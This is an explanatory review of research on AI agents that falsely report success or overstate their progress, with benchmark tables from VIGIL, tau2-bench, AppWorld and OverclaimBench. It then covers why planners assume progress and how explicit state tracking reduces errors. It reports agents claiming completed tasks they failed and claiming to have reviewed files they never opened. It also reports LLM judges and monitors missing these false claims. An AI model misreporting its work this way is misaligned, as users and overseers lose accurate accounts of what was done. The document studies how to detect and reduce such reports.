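Most benchmarks score only whether the agent completed the task. VIGIL, introduced in *Done, But Not Sure* (May 2026), scores the agent's final report separately. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, where the agent sees one camera image per step and is not told whether its actions worked. The agent must end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a program compares the report with the hidden state of the house.

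The first score, W, is the share of episodes that end in the required state. The second, B, also requires a correct final report. W − B is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but failed to report it correctly. It doesn't include false claims about unfinished tasks, so the benchmark counts them separately.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Goal reached and correctly reported (B) | False reports | False reports per episode counted in B |
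|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 36.2% | 25.5% | 0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 3.3 |

W − B can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's W − B is only 4.1 points, close to Doubao's 3.3, mainly because the model rarely reached the goal. It made more than three false reports for each success it reported correctly.

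InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% of episodes, about as often as Doubao, but correctly reported reaching it in only 17.4% of all episodes. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting, often because it kept walking around the house. These omissions are reporting failures, but they don't overstate progress.

False reports include wrong answers as well as false claims of success. In 125 episodes, the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp is on. Among the false claims of success, 65–88% (depending on the model) came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object. Few or none came when the task was nearly finished.

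The researchers also tested whether the false reports came from agents getting stuck. They added one signal for an object out of reach and another for a blocked path, neither of which indicated whether the task was complete. With these signals, the share of episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and it reported nearly all of the extra successes correctly. GPT-5.4's share rose by 4.5 points, but its rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points and stayed above 50%.

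Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its false reports fell by 23.0 points, while correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 and episodes without a report by 8.5. The remaining 13.6 points must have gone to other endings, which may include accurate reports of failure. Those would be an improvement over false reports, but they can't raise B, which requires the agent to reach the goal. A score for reporting should therefore give credit for them too.

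### How often agents falsely claim success

In an ordinary conversation, the agent's final report is usually a sentence to the customer. In June 2026, Advani analyzed 9,876 published τ²-bench runs from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". By this method, the agent falsely claimed success in 616 of the failures (35.6%) and admitted failure in 753, while the other 361 were ambiguous. If every ambiguous case were a false claim of success, the share would be 56.5%.

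A human reviewer agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of a sample of 200, which contained no ambiguous cases, but the search doesn't test whether the claim in the message is true. An agent that correctly cancels one booking, forgets a second request and says "your booking has been cancelled" would count as a false success because the whole task failed. This may be good enough for a monitoring system, but it overstates how often the claim itself is untrue.

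The share of false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the Qwen model's false successes, the reasoning often included an argument that the action should have worked, but no check that it had. More reasoning therefore didn't prevent false successes in that model, though this may not hold for others.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Its agents enter "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. The runs came from much older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever entered "fail". Of the 1,879 failed runs in which these agents entered a status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success".

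That percentage leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without entering any status. Counting those runs as failures lowers the share of failures reported as successes to about 49%. The two designs entered "success" 2,014 times in all, and about 71% of those claims were false. On τ²-bench, where agents completed most tasks, about 7% of success claims were false, if every successful run ended with such a claim. The two benchmarks therefore differ much more in how reliable a claim of success is than in the share of failures reported as successes.

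### Why language-model judges missed false success

Advani also asked whether a second language model could find the false successes by reading the run. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge gives every run a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

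AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 tends to rank the pairs the wrong way round.

The five judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read about 300 τ²-bench runs under several prompts. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the runs without the agent's last message. Telling the judges to check each requirement or go through the run turn by turn didn't help much, and neither did giving them the task's full specification.

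Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. In a comparison of false successes with honest failures, AUROC fell to 0.18–0.30. A perfect judge would have scored 0.5, rating both groups equally because both had failed. The judges recognized failure much more readily when the agent admitted it.

But confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Without that message, a judge still has to work out from a long list of tool calls what the database now contains. This kind of state tracking is also difficult for planners. The five judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at it.

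Simple classifiers did better on τ²-bench. One of them counts words and word pairs in the agent's closing message and adds up a learned weight for each. Its AUROC was 0.85 on tasks not seen in training. It recognizes phrasing typical of false successes but doesn't check whether the agent completed the task. It therefore transfers poorly, and its AUROC was 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

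The labels also came from phrases in the closing message, so the classifier might have learned little more than the labeling rule. Advani trained a version on everything except that message. On randomly divided runs, its score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, which makes that objection much weaker.

The paper's claim about the classifier's practical advantage is less reliable. Advani reports that a reviewer who reads the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a reviewer who reads 10% of the runs can find at most about 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect judge. AUROC doesn't depend on these shares, so it is better evidence that the classifier outperformed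 the judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but neither figure measures how well a monitor would find the false claims among all claims of success. The test runs were all failures, in which the agent either falsely claimed success or honestly reported "fail". The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The classifier had learned to separate the two groups, but the agent's own status entry already shows which group a run belongs to.

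### Does an independent check reduce false success?

False successes made up about 47% of failures in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom (15 of 442). Only the agent can change the records in airline and retail, whereas the simulated customer in telecom shares control with the agent and can test whether the phone works. If the agent wrongly announces a repair, the customer may report that the connection is still down, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself before the conversation ends.

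Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and differs from the others in many ways. The labeling may account for part of the gap. The search phrases are about reservations, orders and refunds, so they fit false claims in airline and retail tasks better than a false claim that mobile data is working. Another 18% of telecom failures were ambiguous. Even if all of them were false successes, the total would be only about 21%, so the labeling alone can't explain the gap.

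Wang and colleagues' results add a little evidence from a version of the telecom tasks without a customer. GPT-4.1 ended 63 of 114 tasks with its own stop signal and a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 did so in 30. Agents can therefore stop too early in telecom when nobody else is there to object, although a zero score doesn't prove that the agent claimed success. A proper test would run the same models on the same tasks with a customer who can check the phone and with one who can't.

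### Reports of how much work the agent did

Some reports are more about what the agent did than about the state of the environment. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents accurately report which files they have read. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks that involve reviewing 100 to 519 files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a task fit within each proprietary model's context window, so those models could have read them all.

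The evidence comes from the run's log. A file counts as touched if the agent's tool output contains at least one line unique to that file. This standard is generous because an agent can meet it without reading most of the file. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the agent's final reply and report together with the list of touched and untouched files, and classifies what the agent said about its coverage. This judge's task is easier than that of Advani's judge because a program has already determined which files were touched, though the judge can still misread an ambiguous sentence.

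Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews in September 2026, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file untouched. An incomplete review can still be honest, because an agent may reasonably search for the relevant files and say that it did.

| What the agent said | Reviews | Share of incomplete reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% | 35.9% |
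| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 13.3% |

Only the first row shows clear false progress reports. Smyth and colleagues group the first two rows as "misleading", which is reasonable from the user's point of view, but the combined figure hides differences between models. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews and never left a gap unmentioned without making that claim. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%.

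The true rate of overclaiming is probably higher, because the generous standard doesn't count agents that open every file, read only part of each, and claim to have read everything in full. Among the reviews that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users could at least see that some files still needed review.

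Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work would help. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they required subagents (helper agents that each take part of the job) in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so a review with gaps was less likely to disclose them. The paper concludes that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Misleading reviews still fell from about 46% to about 31% of all reviews, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

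These rates come from large, demanding tasks that the researchers designed partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates show that current agents can misreport work recorded in their own logs, but not how often they do so in everyday file reviews.

### False progress without a report

An agent can also act on false progress without saying anything about it. Hou and colleagues studied navigation agents, which follow written directions through a simulated building using camera images. They split each set of directions into K parts and measured the attention pⱼ that the model gave to part j just before choosing an action. Attention is the weight that a model places on each piece of its input. The average position of that attention is

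μ = Σⱼ pⱼ (j − 1)/(K − 1)

which runs from 0, when all the attention is on the first part, to 1, when it is all on the last.

In 100 failed runs of the NaVIDA agent, μ moved toward the end of the directions even though the agent had left the route. When μ was at least 0.95, the agent had closed an average of 18% of the original distance to the goal in failed runs, compared with 80% in successful runs. In one example, the agent lost its way because of an ambiguous "tan couch" and took similar-looking rooms as evidence that it had passed through the dining room. It then stopped indoors while following the instruction to wait outside the house.

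To test this explanation, Hou and colleagues replaced recent off-route images in the agent's history with plain gray ones. In over 91% of these tests, μ moved back toward an earlier part of the directions, so the off-route images had been pushing it forward. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison that replaced images from the correct route, because if an agent uses images to keep its place, μ might move back after the agent loses any of them, even ones it had read correctly.

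Attention is only an indirect sign of what the agent treats as finished. The decision to stop is easier to score, because an agent that stops is in effect claiming to have arrived. Hou and colleagues trained a small network on the model's internal states to recognize mistaken stops. On held-out routes from one benchmark, it caught 47% of failures, and 84% of its alarms were correct, with an AUROC of 0.85. The model's own stopping probability was almost useless as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.52.

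When the network raised an alarm, the system deleted some or all of the earlier images and let the agent continue. NaVIDA's success rate on that benchmark rose from 61.4% to 67.0%, compared with 63.3% when the agent continued with its history intact. Deleting the images helped, but may not have done so by moving μ back. In a separate test on the failed runs, deleting the earliest 40% of images moved μ by only 0.026 on average, yet changed the agent's decision about stopping in 60% of cases.

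## How to find out why a planner assumes progress

A planner may try to take milk from a closed fridge because it hasn't learned that the door must be open, its input didn't show the door, it lost track of the door's state, or it chose the wrong step despite correctly identifying the door as closed. These causes all produce the same faulty step in a plan, but you can tell them apart by rerunning the failed case and changing one thing at a time.

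| Test | Result | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what has to be true before the robot can take the milk | The model leaves out the open door | Missing knowledge |
| Ask for the state after k actions | The answers get worse as k grows, and supplying the true state fixes the plan | Lost state |
| Supply the true state and ask for the next action | The model still tries to take the milk | Poor choice |
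| Show the agent the result of each action, or hide it | The error disappears when the agent can see the door | Missing observation |
| Compare the agent's report with its own log | The log shows a closed door, but the report says the milk is on the table | Misreporting |

The order of the tests matters because a model that doesn't know a precondition will probably fail the later ones too. In cases of lost state, unlike missing observation, the model had enough information to work out the true state.

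Each test needs several runs, including some of the unchanged case. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models each planning problem three times. GPT-5.4 solved 31% of the problems on some attempts but not others, so a single successful rerun could easily be luck.

### Does the model know the precondition?

Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, tested seven models with multiple-choice questions. They gave the models a state and four actions, and asked which action was possible. They also gave them a starting state and a list of actions, and asked for the resulting state. The tests covered Blocksworld, where the planner stacks blocks, and four other standard planning domains. GPT-4 Turbo did best on both types of question. It averaged 71% on possible actions, where guessing would score 25%, and 69% on resulting states.

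These models are now old, but GPT-4 Turbo's results in each domain show why it is worth running both tests.

| Domain | Chose the possible action | Gave the correct resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62% | 68% |
| Ferry | 84% | 90% |
| Grippers | 86% | 86% |
| Depots | 84% | 16% |
| Minigrid | 38% | 86% |

In Depots, the model usually recognized the possible action but rarely described the new state correctly, while the reverse was true in Minigrid. The domains also differ in how much there is to describe, and Hirsch and colleagues attribute the low score for describing states in Depots to its many types of object.

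A model can have the information about a precondition and still fail to use it. In *Prime the search*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025) gave models the definitions of a robot's actions and a list of which objects were in the way of others. The models often planned to pick up an obstructed object anyway, unless the prompt first asked them to state the problem's possible challenges. The paper gives no rate, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the kitchen benchmark's models also broke rules that were in their prompt. A correct answer about the fridge door therefore rules out missing knowledge as the cause, but it doesn't show that the planner will use that knowledge.

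### Can it keep track of the state?

In the 2024 tests, the models' average success at giving the resulting state was 80% lower after seven actions than after one. Hirsch and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes and found two common types. Some answers contradicted themselves, such as by saying that a block had nothing on top of it and also had another block on top of it. Others ignored an action, such as by describing a door as locked after the plan had unlocked it. Contradictory states are particularly likely to cause skipped prerequisites, because the planner can use one of the two states to justify a step.

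Newer models are much better at predicting the result of a sequence of actions. *LLM-BabyBench* uses a grid world of rooms, doors, keys and balls, and its prompts describe the whole grid and all the rules. In its prediction task, the model reads a sequence of actions and gives the agent's final position and direction. Kimi-K2.5 was correct 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 92%. For sequences of 26 or more actions, Kimi-K2.5 was correct 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77%.

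However, the task doesn't cover which doors are open or what the agent is carrying, the facts that a planner gets wrong when it assumes progress. Malek and colleagues also note that if nothing blocks the agent's path, a model can work out the answer without considering the layout. A test for hallucinated progress should therefore check the specific facts that later steps need, such as whether the fridge is open.

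### When one error leads to others

A long task can go wrong even when the model has no planning to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

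Solved for the number of steps, the earlier clean-plan formula gives the length at which the share of error-free runs falls to s, if the model gets every step right with the same probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a length of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693.

In the experiment, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct, but did worse the more errors the history contained. The length of the history therefore can't fully explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also tends to continue a pattern of mistakes.

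Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may have taught these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the history no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, which lends some support to the second explanation.

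The same replacement works as a test on an agent's transcript. If the agent wrongly recorded "fridge open", a tester can correct that entry and rerun the remaining steps. Any errors that disappear depended on the false entry. Scoring each update against the agent's own previous record, as Sinha and colleagues do, also helps, because otherwise one early mistake makes every later total look wrong.

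Adding numbers is much simpler than the work most agents do, but the paper reports that earlier errors also led to further errors in household, web-shopping and general-assistant benchmarks.

### What transformers can and can't track

Most LLMs are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. This limits how many dependent updates they can work through before producing the next word. One of the hardest cases is the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under a cup and keeps swapping the cups. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve such problems at every length if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's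 length.

Most plans need an easier kind of state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels and tests models on each. The household examples below are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

| Kind of change | Household example | Results for leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|
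| Set a value once | Cracking an egg | Good |
| Replace a value with a given one | Opening or closing the fridge | Good |
| Change a value relative to the current one | Pressing a button that turns a light on or off | Much worse on longer sequences |
| Swap values between variables | Repeatedly swapping the contents of five cupboards | Much worse on longer sequences, near zero on the hardest |

Ordinary planning actions mostly belong in the second row. In the state equation used to define an executable plan, an action makes a fact true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. If every action succeeds, the model only has to find the last action that changed a fact to tell whether it is true. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly explains that transformers often manage despite their limits because they can look back over the whole input, which turns many tracking problems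 into retrieval.

The theoretical limit is therefore an unlikely explanation for a forgotten fridge door in a 25-step plan. It matters more for long records with many swaps or relative changes. Even replacing values may become unreliable in very long records, because there are problems at this level that researchers don't expect transformers to solve at every length.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because the model reads each step back in before continuing. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conjectures, for any system with a finite number of states, some transformer can track it by writing a number of steps proportional to the input's length. The proof doesn't show that trained models behave this way. The same paper tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps.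 Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, but five models solved at most one.

Written reasoning also made a large difference in the running-total task when Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176. However, this result doesn't test the theoretical limit, because addition doesn't have to happen in order.

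A model may also pass short tests with a method that fails on longer ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track swaps and found that they learned one of two methods. One combines the swaps in groups. The other first rules out some answers by checking whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even. One method is more robust than the other, so k in the state test should go at least as high as the length of the longest plan the planner will have to write.

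### Does it choose badly when it knows the state?

*LLM-BabyBench* also asks models to write a complete sequence of actions that reaches a red ball. The reference solution length comes from OmniBot, a program that can solve every problem in the benchmark.

| Model | Correct final state after 26 or more actions | Successful plans, 21–30 actions needed | Successful plans, more than 30 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
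| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 59.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 48.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 45.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 18% | 0% | 2.0% |

Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can simulate this world over distances at which they can't reliably plan. The prediction and planning tasks use different grids, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, so more reasoning might improve the results. Because the models receive the true state only at the start, a plan could still fail because the model loses track of the state partway through. Asking for one action at a time, and supplying the true state each time, would better separate losing track of the state from poor planning.

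In their written reasoning, the two Claude models propose an L-shaped route, check it for obstacles, and shift it by a row or column if something is in the way. On the largest grids, Opus mentioned blocked paths more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones (7.9 times compared with 2.5), so the failures don't come from a lack of checking. Malek and colleagues think the models fail because they keep no record of the routes they have ruled out and eventually settle on one they haven't checked. They based this explanation on one response they read in full, and checked it against others with help from a model.

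One of Kimi-K2.5's failed plans shows how a bad choice leads to assumed progress. Nine of its 23 actions tried to move the agent forward into the same gray ball. The plan continued as though the agent had moved, and the agent finished eight cells from its target. The prompt gave the ball's position, so a missing observation did not cause the failure.

### Where plans first become impossible to carry out

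In a third task, the model breaks a mission into subgoals, such as going to an object or opening a door. OmniBot then carries them out, either exactly as written or with any missing steps added. OmniBot isn't given the mission, so it can't add a goal that the model left out.

With OmniBot's help, 76–89% of the models' answers completed the mission, compared with only 36–72% without it. The gap almost disappeared in single-room missions, which have no doors. On the 19 missions that required ten or more subgoals, none of the 399 answers completed the mission without help.

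Malek and colleagues reran those 399 answers and recorded what OmniBot had to add. The first action it added was most often opening a door, as it was for 46% of Kimi-K2.5's answers and 89% of Llama-4-Maverick's. The missions required an average of 4.4 door openings, and OmniBot had to add 3.4 of them. The models' answers included 57% of the necessary pickups but only 23% of the necessary door openings.

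The planners usually included the doors that the mission mentioned. When one mission required opening a red door, GPT-5.4 included that step but left out the other doors on the route, and OmniBot had to add three.

Not all of these additions are skipped prerequisites. OmniBot always puts an object down after picking it up, even when the mission doesn't require it, and an answer that omits this step fails the unaided test. A model might also take "go to the key" to include opening doors on the way, much as "get the milk from the fridge" includes opening the fridge. Adding only an instruction that each door needs its own subgoal would show how many of the omissions come from that interpretation.

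### Could the planner see what it needed?

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares planners that fill in missing facts with planners that rely only on what they have observed. In one test, the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. "Aggressive" agents assume the missing connections and plan all the way to the coin, replanning whenever a move fails. "Conservative" agents plan only as far as the known connections allow.

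When the prompt included the full map, the two strategies usually performed the same. The main exception was a conservative agent that wrote its plans in PDDL and failed to update its own location, which is a case of lost state. Without the map, more than half of the aggressive planners' plans used a connection that the agent had not observed, while conservative planners almost never did this. The aggressive agents failed many more attempts but solved about as many problems, because they could try again.

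These rates don't show how often a planner makes assumptions without being told to, because the researchers instructed the aggressive agents to make them. The conservative agents' results are more informative because they show that the models could keep to observed facts when instructed to. If the same instruction makes a planner's assumptions disappear, the planner can distinguish observations from guesses, and the original prompt allowed it to guess.

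Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. These agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than conservative agents. Those that planned in PDDL often wrote the likely connections into their description of the building, and the paper concludes from this that models treat such statistics almost as facts. But ordinary PDDL cannot express "83% likely", so an agent can use the statistic only by writing it as a fact. The study also did not test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

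To find out why a planner assumes progress, a tester can run it once with the fridge door's state in the prompt and once without it, then label every fact the plan relies on as observed, inferred from an earlier action or assumed. The same comparison works for a building's layout, but a wrong guess there isn't hallucinated progress, because no earlier step could have changed the layout.

For an agent that acts step by step, the equivalent is to add or remove feedback. In the VIGIL experiment, adding signals about failed actions barely reduced GPT-5.4's false reports, so missing feedback explained few of them. If an agent behaves the same way when its action results are hidden, it probably wasn't using them.

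### Does the report match the agent's own log?

If the log wrongly records that the door opened, the error is in what the agent observed or recorded. If the log is correct and the report is wrong, the agent had the information it needed, as did the agents in OverclaimBench that claimed to have read files their logs showed they had never opened.

The next step is to give the log to the same model in a new session and ask a narrow question, such as whether the door opened. A wrong answer suggests that the model has trouble reading the log. A correct answer suggests that the error came from how it wrote the original report. It may not have checked the log, or it may have claimed success despite what the log showed. Changing only the report format, so that "unfinished" is as easy to choose as "finished", would show whether the format encouraged the false claim.

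### Do models learn to leave out obvious steps?

The tests above locate an error but don't show why training produced it. One hypothesis is that models learn to leave out obvious steps because they are trained on instructions in which people left them out, such as a recipe that says to add the milk without saying to open the fridge.

The missing doors in *LLM-BabyBench* fit this hypothesis, since models tended to include the doors named in the mission and omit the rest. The kitchen plans also fit, since they often failed because the agent's hands were full, which recipes rarely mention. Lee and colleagues' observation is consistent with it too, because asking about a problem's challenges prompts the model to write down what instructions usually omit.

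But the models may instead have left out doors because they had trouble with routes, which the planning results show is common. To list a door that the mission doesn't name, a model has to work out which rooms the agent will pass through. On missions where OmniBot's own initial plan needed one or two additions, 66% of Kimi-K2.5's answers worked unaided, compared with 4% of Qwen2.5-72B's. So if learning from human instructions does create this habit, some models largely overcome it.

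None of these studies varied the training text, so the hypothesis remains untested. A first test could use a route with only one door and name that door in half of the missions. If models leave the door out of their plans only when the mission doesn't name it, finding the route can't be the main problem. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same plans, but with the obvious steps deleted for one copy, and run both models' plans through the same executor.

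### Does training reward the appearance of completion?

The other hypothesis is that a model may learn to report success falsely if training rewards answers that look finished. Advani's results make this plausible, because the language-model judges in that study often missed false successes, and a developer who used similar judges to assign rewards could reward false claims.

That argument is about what could happen, and the studies of false reports did not examine how developers trained the models. False claims of success were far more common in some of the models Advani studied than in others, so any such effect must vary greatly, and GPT-6 Astra tended to understate its progress. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may instead have made models less likely to repeat their mistakes, although they did not test this separately.

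False claims of success may depend more on what the reward measures than on whether training uses rewards. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one when a judge approves its final message and the other when a check of the environment shows that the task is complete. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on the judge's approval should make more false claims of success on new tasks, even if both complete the same number.

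## Reducing the error by tracking the state explicitly

A planner that loses track of the state can keep a written record of it. The model writes down what is true at the start, checks each new action against the record before adding it to the plan, and updates the record after every action. A symbolic checker makes the same checks after the plan is finished, but here the model makes them while writing the plan. The method therefore won't help if the model hasn't learned a prerequisite, such as that the fridge has to be open.

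### The procedure

1. Write down the starting state, including every changeable fact that a later step may depend on.
2. Propose the next action and list its preconditions.
3. Test each precondition against the record.
4. If one fails, change the action or add a step before it, and test again.
5. If all of them hold, predict the action's effects, update the record and continue.
6. After the last action, test the goal and look for anything left in an unsafe state.

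The fragment below follows the rules of Lu and colleagues' kitchen benchmark, where the agent can hold only one object at a time. The agent stands at an open cabinet with empty hands and needs a bowl and an egg.

| Draft plan | Record after the step | Revised plan | Record after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the bowl | Holding bowl | Grab the bowl | Holding bowl |
| Walk to the fridge | At fridge, holding bowl | Put the bowl on the counter | Hands empty, bowl on counter |
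| Open the fridge | Fridge open, holding bowl | Walk to the fridge | At fridge, hands empty |
| Grab the egg | Test fails: hands not empty | Open the fridge | Fridge open, hands empty |
| | | Grab the egg | Holding egg |

The record doesn't show whether the egg is clean. If the next step is to crack the egg unwashed, every test still passes, although the kitchen's final audit would report a latent failure.

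### Counterfactual foresight

Lu and colleagues call their version of this method counterfactual foresight simulation. Before committing to a step, the model must check the current state, the action's preconditions, its effects (including whether they allow the next intended action) and any hidden hazards. It must also check that everything ends in a safe state. The model still writes the whole plan without feedback from the kitchen. The table compares the results with the baseline on the same 100 tasks.

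| Model | Reasoning settings | Plans with any failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Effort raised from low to high | 87% → 46% | 74% → 38% | 1.75 → 0.47 | 1.11 → 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extended thinking turned on | 89% → 48% | 85% → 35% | 2.64 → 0.54 | 1.06 → 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Unchanged | 99% → 74% | 96% → 62% | 4.88 → 1.66 | 1.66 → 1.23 |
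| Gemini 3 Flash | Unchanged | 83% → 76% | 66% → 75% | 1.97 → 1.08 | 0.50 → 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unchanged | 100% → 100% | 99% → 99% | 5.44 → 4.38 | 1.09 → 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Unchanged | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 4.42 → 4.12 | 1.73 → 1.32 |

The large gains for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't isolate the effect of the prompt, because both models also did more reasoning than in the baseline. DeepSeek V3.2 provides better evidence, because its settings stayed the same and its immediate failures still fell by 66%.

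Llama and Qwen gained little. Their immediate failures fell by 19% and 7%, and neither model produced more plans without such failures. One possible reason is that the prompt tells the model to simulate each step "mentally" and then asks for a numbered list of actions. With their thinking modes off, these two models had no obvious place to write a record of the state. With similar models, it would be better to ask for that record in the output.

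With foresight, Gemini 3 Flash had immediate failures in 75 plans, up from 66, but about 1.4 in each faulty plan instead of 3.0. The increase in faulty plans could be chance. Either way, foresight would have made Gemini's plans easier to repair, but no more of them would have run as written. Lu and colleagues' claim that foresight improved all six models on all failure types is true of average failures per plan, but not of the number of faulty plans.

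For GPT-5.4, the paper's significance tests give an average reduction of 1.48 failures per plan, while the main results imply 2.05. Both reductions are large, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What the state record contributes

Lu and colleagues also split the foresight prompt in two and tested each part on GPT-5.4.

| Failures per plan | Baseline | State tracking only | Safety checks only | Both |
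|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking alone cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent failures unchanged, because latent failures break no listed precondition. In one of GPT-5.4's baseline plans, for example, the agent handles raw bacon and then picks up bread without washing its hands. A record of what the agent is holding stays correct throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. With the full foresight prompt, the model had the agent handle the bread before the bacon.

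The ablation might also show how much of the gain came from extra reasoning, but the paper doesn't give the effort level for the ablation runs. If they all used high effort, the run with only safety checks is a useful control, because its immediate failures fell only from 1.75 to 1.57.

Examples of mistakes can help even without foresight. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures, total failures fell from 2.86 to 1.70 per plan and clean plans rose from 13% to 32%. The foresight prompt in their appendix includes no worked failures, although their comparison of methods lists foresight with a plus sign beneath this result, which suggests they added it to the examples. The prompt's only example is a four-line plan fragment that is also in the baseline prompt.

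The prompt names several hazards, including unwashed fruit, uncooked eggs and a cutting board shared by raw meat and vegetables. The executor's final audit checks for the same kinds of problem. Some of the reduction in latent failures may therefore come from telling the model what to look for. A developer working in another domain would first have to identify the hazards there.

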